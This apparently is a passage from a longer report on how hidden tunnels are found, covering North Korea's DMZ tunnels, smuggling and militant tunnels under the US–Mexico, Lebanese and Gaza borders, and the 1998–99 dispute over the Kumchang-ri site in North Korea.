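Since 1974, the South Korean and US armies have searched for tunnels that North Korea dug under the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip about 250 kilometers long and 4 kilometers wide that has separated the two Koreas since the Korean War truce of 1953. The searchers have had access to the ground, aerial photographs, a fleet of drilling rigs and hundreds of people, and have found four tunnels. According to a South Korean defense white paper cited in The National Interest's *North Korea's Most Lethal Weapon Isn't Nuclear Weapons (It's Underground Tunnels)*, the North's ruler, Kim Il Sung, ordered the digging in September 1971 so that troops could get past the South's fortified front line.

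This search covers far less ground than the national survey estimated above, since the whole DMZ is about 1,000 square kilometers, a thousandth of the area of the country in that estimate. An invasion tunnel also has to cross the Military Demarcation Line, the border along the middle of the DMZ, so searchers know roughly which way the tunnel runs.

The dimensions of the first three tunnels below come from *Tunnel Detection* (Vesecky, Nierenberg and Despain, 1980), a JASON study for DARPA that has the same title as the later Army study. Those of the fourth come from *North Korean Infiltration Tunnels and Clandestine Tunnel #4*, by Lavin and Rogers, and from the website Korean War Educator.

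| Tunnel | Found | Depth | Width × height | Distance dug past the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (west) | November 1974 | 0.5 m | 1.2 × 1.2 m | 1.2 km |
| Second (center) | December 1974 or March 1975 | 50–100 m | 2.2 × 2 m | 2 km |
| Third (west) | October 1978 | About 60 m | 2–3 m across | 435 m |
| Fourth (east) | December 1989 | 145 m | 2.6 × 1.6 m | About 1,050 m |

### How each tunnel came to light

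A South Korean patrol found the first tunnel after noticing that the vegetation changed along a straight line and later seeing steam coming out of the ground. The tunnel had only half a meter of soil above it, and its builders had cut air vents to the surface at intervals. According to an American officer quoted in The National Interest, one soldier then heard voices from a small hole, probed it with his bayonet and fired into it, and North Korean soldiers fired back. A warm lunchbox inside showed that the digging was still going on. Five days later, an explosion in the tunnel killed an American and a South Korean officer during an inspection.

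By then, the South Koreans suspected a second tunnel in the central sector, where they had monitored many explosions in November 1973 and troops had felt the ground shake. They couldn't locate it from the explosions alone, because artillery practice, fortification work and civilian mining caused several thousand near the DMZ every month. Photographs and information from defectors gave them a general idea of where to look. South Korean scientists then listened with seismic instruments and triangulated the source. Vesecky and colleagues could not establish exactly how the scientists did it, but thought that comparing the loudness of the blasting and drilling at several places had played a key role.

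This narrowed the search to a strip 225 meters wide, which lay across the tunnel's suspected path. A drilling crew planned 69 boreholes along the strip, each 7.5 centimeters wide and 100 meters deep. The crew had finished 44 when, in December 1974, a drill broke through and about 6,000 liters of drilling fluid drained into the tunnel. Rock cores, photographs taken down the borehole and finally an intercept tunnel confirmed the find.

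According to a different account from the U.S. Army, a South Korean firm drilled 69 holes and found nothing, and the South Korean government then asked U.S. Army engineers who drilled water wells for help. The American crews arrived in March 1975, worked around the clock for 12 days and hit a void 155 feet (47 meters) down. Lankov (2006), a Korea Times columnist, also dates the discovery to March 1975. The Army published its account more than four decades after the event, and it gives the second tunnel a cross-section of 4 feet by 3, which is close to the size of the first. The 1980 study is therefore probably more reliable on the drilling, though it may have the date wrong.

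If the firm did drill all 69 holes without success, the spacing could explain it. The plan called for one hole every 3.26 meters, and a tunnel 2.2 meters wide, as this one was, has about a 30 percent chance of passing between two holes if it crosses a single row at right angles.

The search for the third tunnel started with a defector, Kim Pu-song, who had worked as a surveyor on the tunnels. South Korean troops spent several years searching the area he described, near the truce village of Panmunjom. A geologist who worked on the drilling told the U.S. Army that the exact spot was hard to locate because it looked different from the south than from the north. Then, on June 10, 1978, an underground explosion forced water out of an old South Korean borehole. Vesecky and colleagues thought that the tunnelers had caused the blast, while the Army blames a faulty charge that they had planted years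 earlier.

The searchers now had a sign of digging at a borehole whose position they knew exactly, but they still needed months to reach the tunnel. According to Vesecky and colleagues, it took three months of digging and drilling to locate the tunnel precisely and sink a counter-tunnel to a depth of 70 meters. By the Army's dates, it took just over four months, until October 17. The diggers found the tunnel 15 meters beyond the point where they had been working. The old borehole was close to the right place, but either the North Koreans had not yet dug that far when the crew drilled it or the drill had narrowly missed the tunnel.

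The fourth tunnel is the best evidence that instruments can find a tunnel. It lies under mountains on the eastern side of the DMZ, near a round valley called the Punchbowl. Lavin and Rogers date the discovery to December 24, 1989, and credit it to a sergeant in the US Army's Tunnel Neutralization Team, a unit set up after the second tunnel. Geologists first mapped the granite of the ridge. Geophysicists then used seismographs to search depths of 100 to 500 feet (30 to 150 meters), parallel to the faults that cut the ridge, and crews drilled boreholes to check the results. Crosshole radar also played a role, which Kim and Ra described in a 1993 symposium paper cited in *Analysis of cross-borehole pulse radar signatures measured at various tunnel angles*. A boring machine 3 meters in diameter then dug the intercept tunnel, and the two governments announced the find on March 3, 1990. Six days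 later, according to Business Insider's *South Korean 'Tunnel Hunters' Fear Surprise Attack By North Korea*, North Korea admitted for the first time that it had dug a tunnel, but claimed that the purpose was to "facilitate peaceful reunification."

Lavin and Rogers mention no defector or other tip, so the choice of that ridge may have rested on geology and seismic data alone. Even then, the find came after 15 years of searching a known border. The North Koreans dug by drilling and blasting, advancing about 4 meters a day by Lavin and Rogers' estimate. At that rate, a tunnel of 2.5 to 3 kilometers takes around two years, and a seismograph in the right valley could have detected blasting for much of that time.

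### Drilling the whole border

For the second tunnel, photographs, defectors and seismic listening reduced 250 kilometers of border to 225 meters, a factor of about 1,100. Without them, the South Koreans would have had to drill everywhere. At one hole every 3.26 meters, the whole border needs

250,000 / 3.26 ≈ 77,000 holes

or 7,700 kilometers of drilling at 100 meters a hole. Vesecky and colleagues put the cost at thousands of dollars per hole. At $3,000 each, the bill would have been about $230 million in the money of the 1970s. If a rig could finish one hole a day, 100 rigs would need about two years.

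A rich government that feared an invasion could have paid for that, but the search would have had large gaps. The fourth tunnel is 145 meters deep, so it would have passed beneath all 77,000 holes. Drilling to 150 meters would raise the total drilling to about 11,500 kilometers. The holes would still miss almost a third of tunnels as wide as the second, and catching them all would take about 114,000 holes, one every 2.2 meters. Much of the eastern sector is also steep mountain, where the searchers lost at least one rig, according to Happer and colleagues. The North Koreans could also have waited for the rigs to leave and then dug underneath.

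With crosshole radar, the drill no longer has to hit the tunnel. At a spacing of 30 meters, covering the border takes about 8,300 holes instead of 77,000. That is still a huge drilling program, and somebody has to interpret the radar signal, which is harder than telling whether a drill broke through.

### Why the instruments went down boreholes

The 1980 JASON study grew out of this problem. After the third tunnel was discovered, DARPA wanted new ways to detect tunnels, and Vesecky and colleagues concentrated on sending radio or sound waves between boreholes at the depth of the tunnel.

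Surface radar was a poor choice because granite absorbs radio waves. A tunnel reflects a signal most strongly when the wavelength is close to the tunnel's circumference. For a tunnel with a radius of 1 meter, that is 6.3 meters, or a frequency of about 28 megahertz in granite. In laboratory tests around this frequency, a core from near the second tunnel weakened the signal by 0.1 decibels per meter when dry and 1 decibel per meter when wet. Granite under the DMZ is probably close to saturated. Radar of the time could tolerate a total loss of at most about 100 decibels, so its signal could travel about 100 meters through wet rock. Because a pulse from the surface has to go down and come back, the radar could reach a depth of 50 meters at best. The second tunnel was at least that deep, and the fourth was nearly three times as deep.

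A wave sent between boreholes crosses the rock only once, over a much shorter distance, and avoids the layers near the surface, which usually absorb and scatter waves more than the rock below. The operator keeps the source at one depth in the first hole, moves the sensor up and down the second, and records how the signal's strength and timing change. Behind a tunnel, the signal weakens and its phase, the position in the wave cycle, shifts. This shadow is sharpest when the tunnel is near the sensor, so Vesecky and colleagues advised swapping the source and sensor and measuring again. They also proposed placing the two boreholes along the expected line of the tunnel rather than on either side of it, because an empty tunnel can carry waves with little loss, much like a pipe.

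The researchers preferred sound to radio because, at the same wavelength, sound loses strength in granite about a tenth as fast as radio does. Their conclusions came from calculations that treated the tunnel as a thin opaque strip in otherwise uniform rock, but real granite contains many other things that cast shadows.

Granite solidifies deep underground, where the pressure is high. When it comes near the surface, the pressure drops and the rock cracks along roughly parallel planes called joints. Joints can be a fraction of a meter apart or more than 5 meters apart, and they usually occur in two or more sets at different angles. Rainwater seeps down them and turns the feldspar and mica to soft clay, so the cracks gradually widen and fill. This weathering has reached depths of 37 to 274 meters at four places in Australia. Song, Park and colleagues, in *Optic Borehole Image and Crosswell Tomography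 in DMZ, ChulWon*, lowered a camera down seven boreholes at the second tunnel and found steep joints running northeast, as well as sets that run northwest and sets that lie flat.

A clay-filled joint imitates a tunnel because it also reflects waves. Vesecky and colleagues calculated how much power comes back when a wave strikes each of them head on:

| Wave | Weathered joint | Tunnel wall |
|---|---|---|
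| Radio | Up to 30%, if the joint is wider than about 20 cm | About 50–80% |
| Sound | Up to 90%, if the joint is a few centimeters wide or more | Nearly all |

Sound travels farther than radio waves, but a joint a few centimeters wide can reflect almost as much of it as a tunnel does. Radio waves distinguish joints from tunnels better. Vesecky and colleagues thought measuring the signal's phase might help, since joints may disturb the phase less than the strength. They still expected "a significant false alarm problem" and advised studying the local geology before choosing a method.

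Korean researchers have since improved the instruments in work over known tunnels. Cho, Jung and Kim (2018) tested a crosshole radar on a tunnel that stopped 1.2 meters short of the line between two boreholes. Like the trials over known caves, this test provides no false-alarm rate.

### Six boreholes and no tunnel

In 1979, a convincing report of a fourth tunnel proved to be a false alarm. Word of the suspected tunnel reached the Washington Post in September. Drillers had found cavities in all six boreholes they sank. An Indian newspaper editorial, reprinted as Girilal Jain Archive's *Another Tunnel*, found the American statement "difficult to dispute" because anyone could see the three earlier tunnels. In October, the British defense attaché in Seoul reported to London that the South Koreans had dug a counter-tunnel to all six boreholes and found that every cavity was natural (Bates 1979,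 *Suspected North Korean Tunnel*).

The six drilling results were not independent, because all six holes went into the same body of rock, so they were less decisive than drilling is supposed to be. The earlier tunnels had also made everyone think a cavity was more likely to be another tunnel. The South Koreans remained convinced there was a tunnel in the area and planned to drill again with a new high-speed rig. The Americans seemed skeptical. Bates suspected that the South Koreans were trying to save face after the leak, wanted to try out the rig and had no other sites to investigate.

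In March 2000, after villagers reported underground sounds, a crew drilled a hole and lowered a camera, which took pictures that seemed to show a tunnel. StrategyPage's *Korea* (2000) reported that South Korea had found another tunnel, but that confirming it would take extensive excavation. Nobody has since added a fifth tunnel to the list. *South Korean tunnel hunters* (Choe, July 2012) reported that the army and private prospectors had drilled thousands of times since 1990 without finding any.

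### What found the tunnels, and how many are missing

Twenty-three years into the search, Happer and colleagues attributed the discovery of the four tunnels mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. They wrote that drilling and geophysical methods served mainly to pinpoint tunnels, often based on what a defector had told the searchers. This fits the first three tunnels well. The steam, the dead or altered vegetation, and the blast that pushed water out of the borehole all count as mistakes. The fourth tunnel fits least well, since published accounts credit geologists and seismographs with finding it.

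The tunnels that were found are also a biased sample, because builders who made no mistakes would have kept theirs hidden. Happer and colleagues report that the North Koreans held artillery practice nearby to cover the seismic signals from blasting. Happer's group concluded that structures deeper than about 30 meters are very hard to find, even with years of effort and free access to the ground above them.

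Nobody knows how many tunnels the search has missed. Happer and colleagues cite defectors who indicated that the North had completed about a dozen tunnels by the 1970s. Kim Pu-song, whose account led to the third tunnel, claimed to have seen nine. When the fourth tunnel became public, the South Korean defense minister accused the North of digging more than 20, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Seoul Report Finding Tunnel Dug by N. Korea as Invasion Path* (1990). The Seattle Times' *Thousands of North Korean tunnels hide arms secrets* (2003) reports that investigators relying on defectors estimated that up to 20 remained hidden.

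Lankov traces one of the higher figures to South Korean and US intelligence, which believed that each North Korean division at the front had orders to dig two tunnels. There were 11 divisions, so there should be 22 tunnels, of which 18 remain undiscovered. This figure is based on orders, and some divisions may have given up, hit water or never started. The four tunnels found so far are 18 percent of the total if there are 22, and a third if there are 12.

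Happer and colleagues expected worsening conditions in the North to bring more defectors and perhaps new tunnel discoveries, but no discoveries followed. The other tunnels may never have reached the South. It may also be that the people who knew their positions have not defected, or could not identify a location on the southern side from what they remembered.

Hahn Sung-chu, a retired South Korean general, searched for tunnels privately using dowsers and announced that he had detected three beneath an apartment building in Seoul. Yoo, in *North Korea Believed to Still Be Digging Tunnels to Seoul*, reports that Hahn's team tried to drill holes for a camera but stopped after detecting what they took to be two explosive devices, which left the claim untested. South Korean officials consider tunnels long enough to reach Seoul unlikely because they would have to pass through a great deal of groundwater,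 and Lankov also thinks they are unlikely.

The empty boreholes drilled since 1990 reveal little about how many tunnels exist. Even 10,000 holes, drilled at the spacing that the South Koreans planned for the second tunnel, would cover only 33 kilometers, or 13 percent of the border. Crews chose where to drill, and each failed search at a place that a defector had named makes that report less credible. But most of the border has probably never had a row of holes close enough together to detect a tunnel 2 meters wide.

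## Tunnels under the US–Mexico and Israeli borders

Searchers have found many more tunnels under the US–Mexico border than under the DMZ. American agents discovered at least 230 between 1990 and 2019, according to Berrien's *At Least 230 Tunnels Discovered Under Southern Border Since 1990*, which cites CBS News. Smugglers dig them mainly to carry drugs past the fences and patrols. As in Korea, searchers know which line a tunnel has to cross and can work freely on one side of it. But the border is about 2,000 miles (3,200 kilometers) long, according to The Marshall Project (2026), or 13 times the length of the DMZ.

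Most of the tunnels found under the US–Mexico border were in a small part of it. *Border Security* (2017), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for the US Congress, lists 67 tunnels that agents discovered in fiscal years 2011 to 2016. Of these, 62 were in the San Diego and Tucson sectors, two of the Border Patrol's nine sectors along the border.

Geography explains much of where smugglers tunnel under the US–Mexico border. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP's Strategy to Address Illicit Cross-Border Tunnels* (2012), the clay-like soil around San Diego suits long tunnels, and buildings on both sides of the border hide their entrances and exits. In Nogales, Arizona, storm drains run under the border, so smugglers only need to dig a short passage into them. Surface water makes tunneling unlikely in places such as the Rio Grande in Texas. Smugglers also prefer to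 dig near official crossings, where traffic noise covers the sound, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Cross Border Drug Smuggling Tunnels Between Mexico and the US*.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that includes the Border Patrol, maps tunnel risk from soil, geography and the locations of earlier tunnels. The map is an inexpensive and sensible guide for searches, but it partly repeats earlier choices about where to look, because undiscovered tunnels in unusual places don't affect it. A 2010 risk assessment for CBP also left out shallow tunnels, machine-bored tunnels and tunnels that connect to drains.

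### How US agents find tunnels

CBP matches its search method to the type of tunnel. Crude, shallow tunnels often cave in, so patrols look for sinkholes. Teams of agents map storm drains and sewers on foot and look for openings that smugglers have cut. For long tunnels with lighting, ventilation and rails, the agency relies on investigative task forces, which gather intelligence on smuggling groups and watch warehouses that may hide an exit.

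No public figures show how many tunnels each method has found, though individual cases give some idea of which methods work. GAO reported that the Border Patrol and the investigators had not used their records to work out which technologies, investigations or patrols were most effective.

The best-documented tunnel ran 1,933 feet (589 meters) from Tijuana to a discount store in San Diego. The Ritz Herald's *Homeland Security Task Force Shuts Down Elaborate Cross-Border Drug Tunnel* (2026) reports that investigators became suspicious in December 2025 because the store had few customers and people were carrying empty suitcases out of it to vehicles and toward the border. In late May 2026, agents saw vans, trucks and freezers moving in a coordinated way, stopped several vehicles and seized more than 1,000 kilograms of cocaine. They searched the store and a nearby mechanic's shop and found the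 entrance under the floor, beneath a hydraulic lift. Surveillance had already narrowed the search to two buildings, so searching them under a warrant was enough to confirm the tunnel.

In April 2025, Border Patrol agents found an unfinished tunnel under part of the Otay Mesa border crossing, east of San Diego. It was nearly 3,000 feet (890 meters) long and reached more than 1,000 feet into the United States. International Business Times UK's *Border Patrol Agents Close 3000-Foot-Long US-Mexico Drug Smuggling Tunnel* (2025) reports that the agents acted on a tip. Mexican police and soldiers found another unfinished tunnel, near Jacumba, California, during an operation at a house 221 feet (67 meters) south of the border, according to HSToday's *Cross-Border Tunnel Discovered with Rail System, Solar Power*.

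None of these accounts describes a sensor finding a tunnel. This is only weak evidence that sensors don't work, because the agencies have good reason to keep quiet about those that do. The DHS Office of Inspector General said that detection equipment might have to operate covertly so that smugglers did not learn of an investigation. The public version of the GAO audit also omits the equipment's capabilities.

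### Sensors on the US border

CBP began looking for tunnel detection technology with government and industry partners in 2008. By 2012, it had found none that worked where its agents operate, although trials of commercial and military systems were still under way. That year the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, started a program to buy equipment. In November 2016, DHS was still comparing the options, partly because the contractor had been waiting for security clearances. Meanwhile, agents used several existing technologies.

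*Seismic Tunnel Detection*, from a project for DHS at NCPA, a University of Mississippi research center, gives some reasons why tunnels are hard to detect. A tunnel may be irregular in shape and too small for the instrument to resolve, and the ground around it is uneven enough to produce many anomalies of its own.

The 2025 Otay Mesa tunnel was 42 inches (1.07 meters) high, 28 inches (0.71 meters) wide and about 50 feet (15 meters) deep at its lowest point. The gravity formula and rock density from the earlier example give an estimated signal of about 1.3 microgals at the surface above that point, compared with an accuracy of 3 to 6 microgals for the gravity survey in Florida. By prospectors' rule of thumb, instruments detect a tunnel out to about three times its diameter, which here would be about 3 meters, a fifth of the depth.

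By 2025, CBP had permanent sensors in some high-risk areas, called the Persistent Surveillance and Detection System. In November 2025, DHS invited bids for a $100 million contract to expand the system in California and elsewhere on the southwest border by the end of 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump adminstration cracking down on cartel tunnels at southwest border*. DHS says the system should detect tunnels continuously and locate the point where one crosses the border "within a certain degree of accuracy." Agents also use it to estimate the tunnel's path to its entrance and exit. These are design goals, and DHS's description includes no detection or false-alarm rate.

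### Tunnels from Lebanon

Israel's search on its northern border covered a much shorter line, the Blue Line, which the United Nations drew between Israel and Lebanon and which is about 120 kilometers long. In December 2018, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) began an operation there against tunnels that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had dug into Israel. The IDF uncovered six in about 40 days.

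According to the IDF's *Operation Northern Shield*, the army became concerned in 2013, five years before the operation, while monitoring Hezbollah's plans. In 2014, it exposed tunnels that Hamas, the Palestinian group that controlled Gaza, had dug into Israel. Hamas and Hezbollah often shared knowledge, so the army formed a task force to look for tunnels in the north. It placed "advanced technological instruments" along the Blue Line in 2016.

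The army knew where to dig before it started. Mishpacha's *Fight at the End of the Tunnel* reports that soldiers drove heavy equipment into an apple orchard and within a few hours reached a tunnel that extended several dozen meters into Israel. Schweitzer and Riemer's *Neutralizing Hezbollah's Tunnel Project* says the operation followed several years of intelligence surveillance. Neither account shows what intelligence and the instruments each contributed to locating the tunnels. The suspicion came from intelligence, since it predates the instruments by three years. The instruments may then have pinpointed tunnels in areas that intelligence had already picked out, as seismic listening did in Korea.

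In December 2018, UN peacekeepers independently confirmed four tunnels near the Blue Line, two of which crossed it. Israel had already located these tunnels, so the findings support the Israeli army's claim that the tunnels existed but not any claim about how it found them.

The last tunnel, which the IDF uncovered on January 13, 2019, was the hardest to detect. JNS's *Israel finds sixth Lebanon terror tunnel, announces completion of IDF operation* describes it as 2,600 feet (800 meters) long and 180 feet (55 meters) deep. This Is Beirut's *Northern Shield* gives a depth of 80 meters for what is probably the same tunnel and dates its discovery to June 2019, after six months of investigation. The later account may be based on a fuller exploration of the tunnel.

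The diggers tried to avoid detection. They worked through hard and semi-hard limestone with a single manual drilling machine, advancing only one or two meters a day, probably from 2014. They packed rock and soil into natural cavities in the limestone, which left less spoil for a satellite or a patrol to see. They also dug no ventilation shafts to the surface, so there were no steam or air vents like those that revealed the first Korean tunnel.

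A year after the operation, the army began laying permanent acoustic and seismic sensors along the Lebanese border, so these sensors played no part in finding the six tunnels. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF lays new infrastructure to detect sounds of Hezbollah digging*, a spokesman said that the project was preventive and that there was no new intelligence about tunnels.

### The barrier around Gaza

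On the Gaza border, Israel tried to stop tunnels altogether. The barrier it completed in December 2021 runs for 40 miles (64 kilometers), took four years to build and cost $1.1 billion, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel completes reality changing Gaza security barrier* (2021). It combines a fence above ground with an underground concrete wall that contains sensors. The project also included radar, cameras, control rooms and a barrier at sea.

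Israel's defense minister, Benny Gantz, said that the barrier "denies Hamas one of the capabilities that it tried to develop." The army's chief of staff called it a game changer, according to Ynetnews' *Israel announces completion of underground Gaza border barrier*. These claims have some weight because diggers have to go through or under the wall even if its sensors fail.

Building the wall was also a way of searching for tunnels, because a trench along the whole border cuts through every tunnel shallower than the trench, including those nobody suspected. UJS, the British Union of Jewish Students, says in a briefing that 20 Hamas tunnels were exposed during construction, but doesn't say whether the trench, sensors or intelligence revealed them. Small Wars Journal reports that Israel said it destroyed 15 tunnels on this border in 2018, and some of the 20 may be among them.

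On October 7, 2023, Hamas fighters broke through the fence with explosives and bulldozers and flew over it on powered paragliders. Nobody has shown that a tunnel under the barrier played a part. This fits Gantz's claim, since Hamas may have given up on tunnels into Israel because of the wall. But Hamas may instead have found the fence easier to cross, in which case the attack is weak evidence of how well the sensors work.

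The war that followed showed how much of Gaza's tunnel network the border search had not covered. By January 2024, after Israeli troops had entered Gaza, Israeli defense officials had raised their estimate of the network's length from about 400 kilometers to between 560 and 720. Gaza covers only about 365 square kilometers, and Israel had watched it closely for decades. Soldiers also found a tunnel about 4 kilometers long and up to 50 meters deep that ended about 400 meters from the Erez border crossing, probably too far away for sensors along the border to detect.

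### Why a fixed line is easier than a survey

The three borders differ in almost everything that affects detection.

| | US–Mexico | Israel–Lebanon | Israel–Gaza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3,200 km | About 120 km | 64 km |
| Ground | Clay-like soil at San Diego, drains at Nogales | Limestone at the largest tunnel | Mostly sand and clay |
| Depth of a deep example | 15 m | 55–80 m | 50 m |
| Digging noise | Traffic near crossings helps to hide it | One manual drill in rock | Soft ground, quieter to dig |
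| Permanent sensors | In some high-risk areas | Acoustic and seismic, from about 2020 | In an underground wall, finished in 2021 |
| Known tunnels | At least 230 in 1990–2019 | 6 in 2018–2019 | 15 destroyed in 2018, 20 exposed during construction |

Length has the largest effect on cost. The Gaza barrier cost $27.5 million a mile, so building the same thing along the whole US–Mexico border would cost about $55 billion. That price includes a fence, radar and a sea barrier, so sensors alone would be cheaper. The $100 million American contract would come to $50,000 a mile if spread over the whole border, so it can pay for a worthwhile system only if CBP concentrates the sensors on short stretches, as it plans to do.

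Even so, monitoring a line takes far fewer sensors than monitoring an area. If engineers buried vibration sensors 40 meters apart, the Gaza border would need 1,600 and the whole US–Mexico border about 80,000. On a square grid with the same spacing, 1,600 sensors would cover only 2.6 square kilometers. Covering the interior of Gaza would take about 228,000, most of them in places Israel did not control.

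A tunnel that crosses the line also has to come close to a sensor. At worst, it passes midway between two sensors, 20 meters to the side of each. At a depth of 15 meters, its distance from the nearest sensor is then

√(20² + 15²) = 25 meters,

which is near the lower end of the 20 to 60 meters over which soil carries a machine's highest-frequency vibrations. At 50 meters down, the distance grows to 54 meters, and detection becomes doubtful. At 80 meters, it is 82 meters, out of range in soil but well within the 200 to 600 meters that Happer and colleagues gave for rock. Hezbollah's deepest tunnel may therefore have been easier to hear than a shallower one in sand, although one manual drill is a weak source.

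Permanent sensors can also record for years, whereas a survey crew takes its readings once, possibly on a day when nobody is digging. At one or two meters a day, the Lebanese diggers would have needed 100 to 200 days to cover the last 200 meters before the border, so analysts who missed the noise in one week could have caught it in another. Several weeks of weak signals from the same spot are more convincing than a single strong one.

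A year of recordings also reduces false alarms, because a natural cave makes no new noise from month to month, so an analyst can ignore it and look for changes. Steady traffic is also easier to subtract than an unfamiliar sound, though it still drowns out quiet digging. Smugglers' preference for busy crossings suggests that they know this.

A line of sensors can guard a border or the perimeter of a known site, but it can't search a country for hidden underground facilities. A weapons store or command post inside a territory doesn't have to cross the border. Even at the border, sensors installed after the digging has ended may never detect a tunnel, and attackers can cross above ground, as Hamas did.

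### Tunnels that nobody counts

As in Korea, nobody knows how many tunnels exist under any of these borders, so the detection rate can't be calculated from the number found. According to GAO, Border Patrol officials gave this as a reason they had no performance measure for their tunnel work.

Trends in discoveries are hard to interpret because the total number of tunnels is unknown. Discoveries on the US border fell from 18 in fiscal year 2011 to 9 in fiscal year 2016, but smugglers may have dug fewer tunnels or hidden them better. The Cato Institute's *CBP has found 40 tunnels under Trump's border wall*, using data obtained from CBP, reports 40 discoveries from 2017 to 2021, including 11 in 2020. The institute links the increase that year to the rapid construction of a border wall, which could have pushed smugglers underground. But construction crews and their digging machines might also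 have exposed tunnels that were already there.

The number of discovered tunnels is uncertain. The inspector general counted "more than 140" as of September 2012. Adding every later discovery in the GAO and Cato figures up to 2019 gives fewer than 220, even with some tunnels counted twice, but CBS News reported at least 230 by 2019. Part of the difference may come from the inspector general's rounding, and the agencies may count differently. GAO, for example, excludes cases in which smugglers use an existing drain without altering it.

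Knowing how old tunnels are when agents find them would help estimate how many are still undiscovered. In 2017, DHS scientists were working on a way to estimate a tunnel's age and how much traffic had passed through it. If agents find ten tunnels a year, each after two years of use, then about 20 of the tunnels they will eventually find are in use at any moment. The calculation can't estimate how many tunnels agents will never find.

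Agencies with permanent sensors could measure the sensors' detection rate more directly by using tunnels that investigators found through informants or surveillance. For each of these tunnels that passes beneath a sensor line, the agency can check whether the sensors raised an alarm before the investigators arrived. If they did so for four tunnels out of ten, the best estimate of the detection rate is 40 percent, although a sample that small is consistent with rates from about 12 to 74 percent. The estimate would probably be too high, because smugglers careless enough to attract investigators may also dig more noisily than the rest.

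The Gaza trench offered a better test, because it could expose tunnels that neither intelligence nor sensors had detected. If the army kept a list of the tunnels it suspected before digging began, it could compare that list with the tunnels the trench cut through. The comparison would give a detection rate for tunnels within the trench's depth. The public record on these borders lacks such a figure.

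## Suspected underground nuclear sites in North Korea and Iran

Satellites photographed digging at Kumchang-ri in North Korea and at Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain in Iran, and the arguments that followed were mostly about what the digging was for. A large cavern inside a mountain is harder to interpret than a tunnel under a border, whose purpose is usually clear as soon as police or soldiers break into it. A reactor, a hall of uranium centrifuges, a command post and a grain store can all lie behind the same kind of entrance.

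In the 1990s, American intelligence had to watch known sites in North Korea and look for unknown ones. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, the North froze its reactor and plutonium-separation plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear center, in return for fuel oil and new power reactors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitored the frozen plants, so the agencies turned to looking for secret work elsewhere. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), a retrospective by a former CIA analyst, calls this "a fundamentally different and more difficult challenge" than watching a known location.

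### What the satellites showed at Kumchang-ri

The United States found Kumchang-ri by national technical means (its own satellites and other remote sensors), according to the State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* of May 28, 1999. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, which spells the name differently, describes the evidence. Photographs from 1989 showed pipelines and tunnels under construction, and analysts later determined that the military crew that had built Yongbyon was also working there. The heaps of excavated soil suggested a cavern big enough for a reactor or a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, and the dams and pipeline could have been part of a cooling system.

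South Korean reports described a 3,000-volt fence around an artificial lake at Kumchangni and a facility with a volume of 400,000 cubic meters, enough for a 200-megawatt reactor, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni*. In October 1998, a South Korean opposition lawmaker claimed that the site would eventually supply plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

The suspicion had become public on August 17, 1998, when the New York Times reported that US agencies believed the complex was the centerpiece of a revived weapons program. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998) summarizes the story, which rested on satellite photographs and other intelligence that officials would not describe. The Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* reported the analysts' estimate of the workforce. Both newspapers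 placed the site 25 miles (40 kilometers) northeast of Yongbyon, but it lies to the northwest.

American agencies disagreed about the same evidence. In a 2013 CNN article, the journalist Mike Chinoy quotes Sandy Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, recalling that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was "adamant." Its analysts thought the roads were typical of a nuclear facility and the hole was perfectly suited to a reactor. Another senior official told Chinoy he could see innocent explanations for nearly everything the DIA pointed to.

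A week after the leak, however, the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August 1998* (1998) cited one source as saying that DIA experts had tentatively concluded that the tunnels might serve an industrial or military purpose unrelated to nuclear weapons. Berger, speaking nine years later, may have remembered the agency as more united than it was, or the source may have been wrong. Officials agreed in August 1998 that they had no hard information about what the excavation was for.

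Froscher thinks analysts' expectations played a part. In 1994, the DIA's director had told Congress that North Korea would continue its weapons program whatever agreements it signed, and analysts who are sure that a secret plant exists are likely to think they have found one.

Suppose that North Korea has 1,000 large underground works and that exactly one hides a reactor. Suppose also that dams, power lines, a military crew and big spoil heaps appear together at the reactor site and at 2 percent of the other works, or about 20 places. A site with all these signs then has a 1 in 21 chance, about 5 percent, of being the reactor. An analyst who believes that the North has ten hidden reactors would put the chance at 10 / (10 + 19.8), or 34 percent, from the same photographs. A sharper image of the dam would not settle the difference, because it comes from the assumed base rate of hidden reactors.

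### Nine months of bargaining

American diplomats first asked for access, but in November 1998 the envoy Charles Kartman spent 12 hours in talks in Pyongyang without getting acceptable terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. The State Department said that month that it did not yet consider the site a violation of the Agreed Framework and wanted to resolve the question before it became one.

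According to NTI, the North Koreans at first insisted that the site was for storing food and that the Americans would have to pay $300 million to see it. The Arms Control Association reports that the two sides reached an agreement on March 16, 1999, after a fourth round of talks that lasted more than two weeks.

Accounts differ on what the United States gave in return for the visit. Chinoy mentions 100,000 tons of potatoes, and Froscher mentions 400,000 tons of food aid. NTI counts 600,000 tons of food after the inspection, worth about $300 million, the sum the North had first demanded. Officially, the United States paid nothing for the visit. According to the Arms Control Association, Washington agreed to a pilot program for growing potatoes and insisted that its food aid was purely humanitarian.

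### Two visits to an empty tunnel complex

A team of 14 Americans reached North Korea on May 18, 1999, and was at the site from May 20 to May 22. The State Department described their work in a June 25 statement, which appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). After a tour led by the local official in charge, the team spent two days underground and crossed the tunnels several times on a route it chose. The Americans measured every underground area of the main complex, filmed it and photographed some of the buildings above ground. They saw no sign that the North Koreans were hiding any part of the complex.

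The digging was almost finished, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there. Above ground, they saw dams under construction and an electric substation. The imagery analysts had therefore been right about the dams and the scale of the digging.

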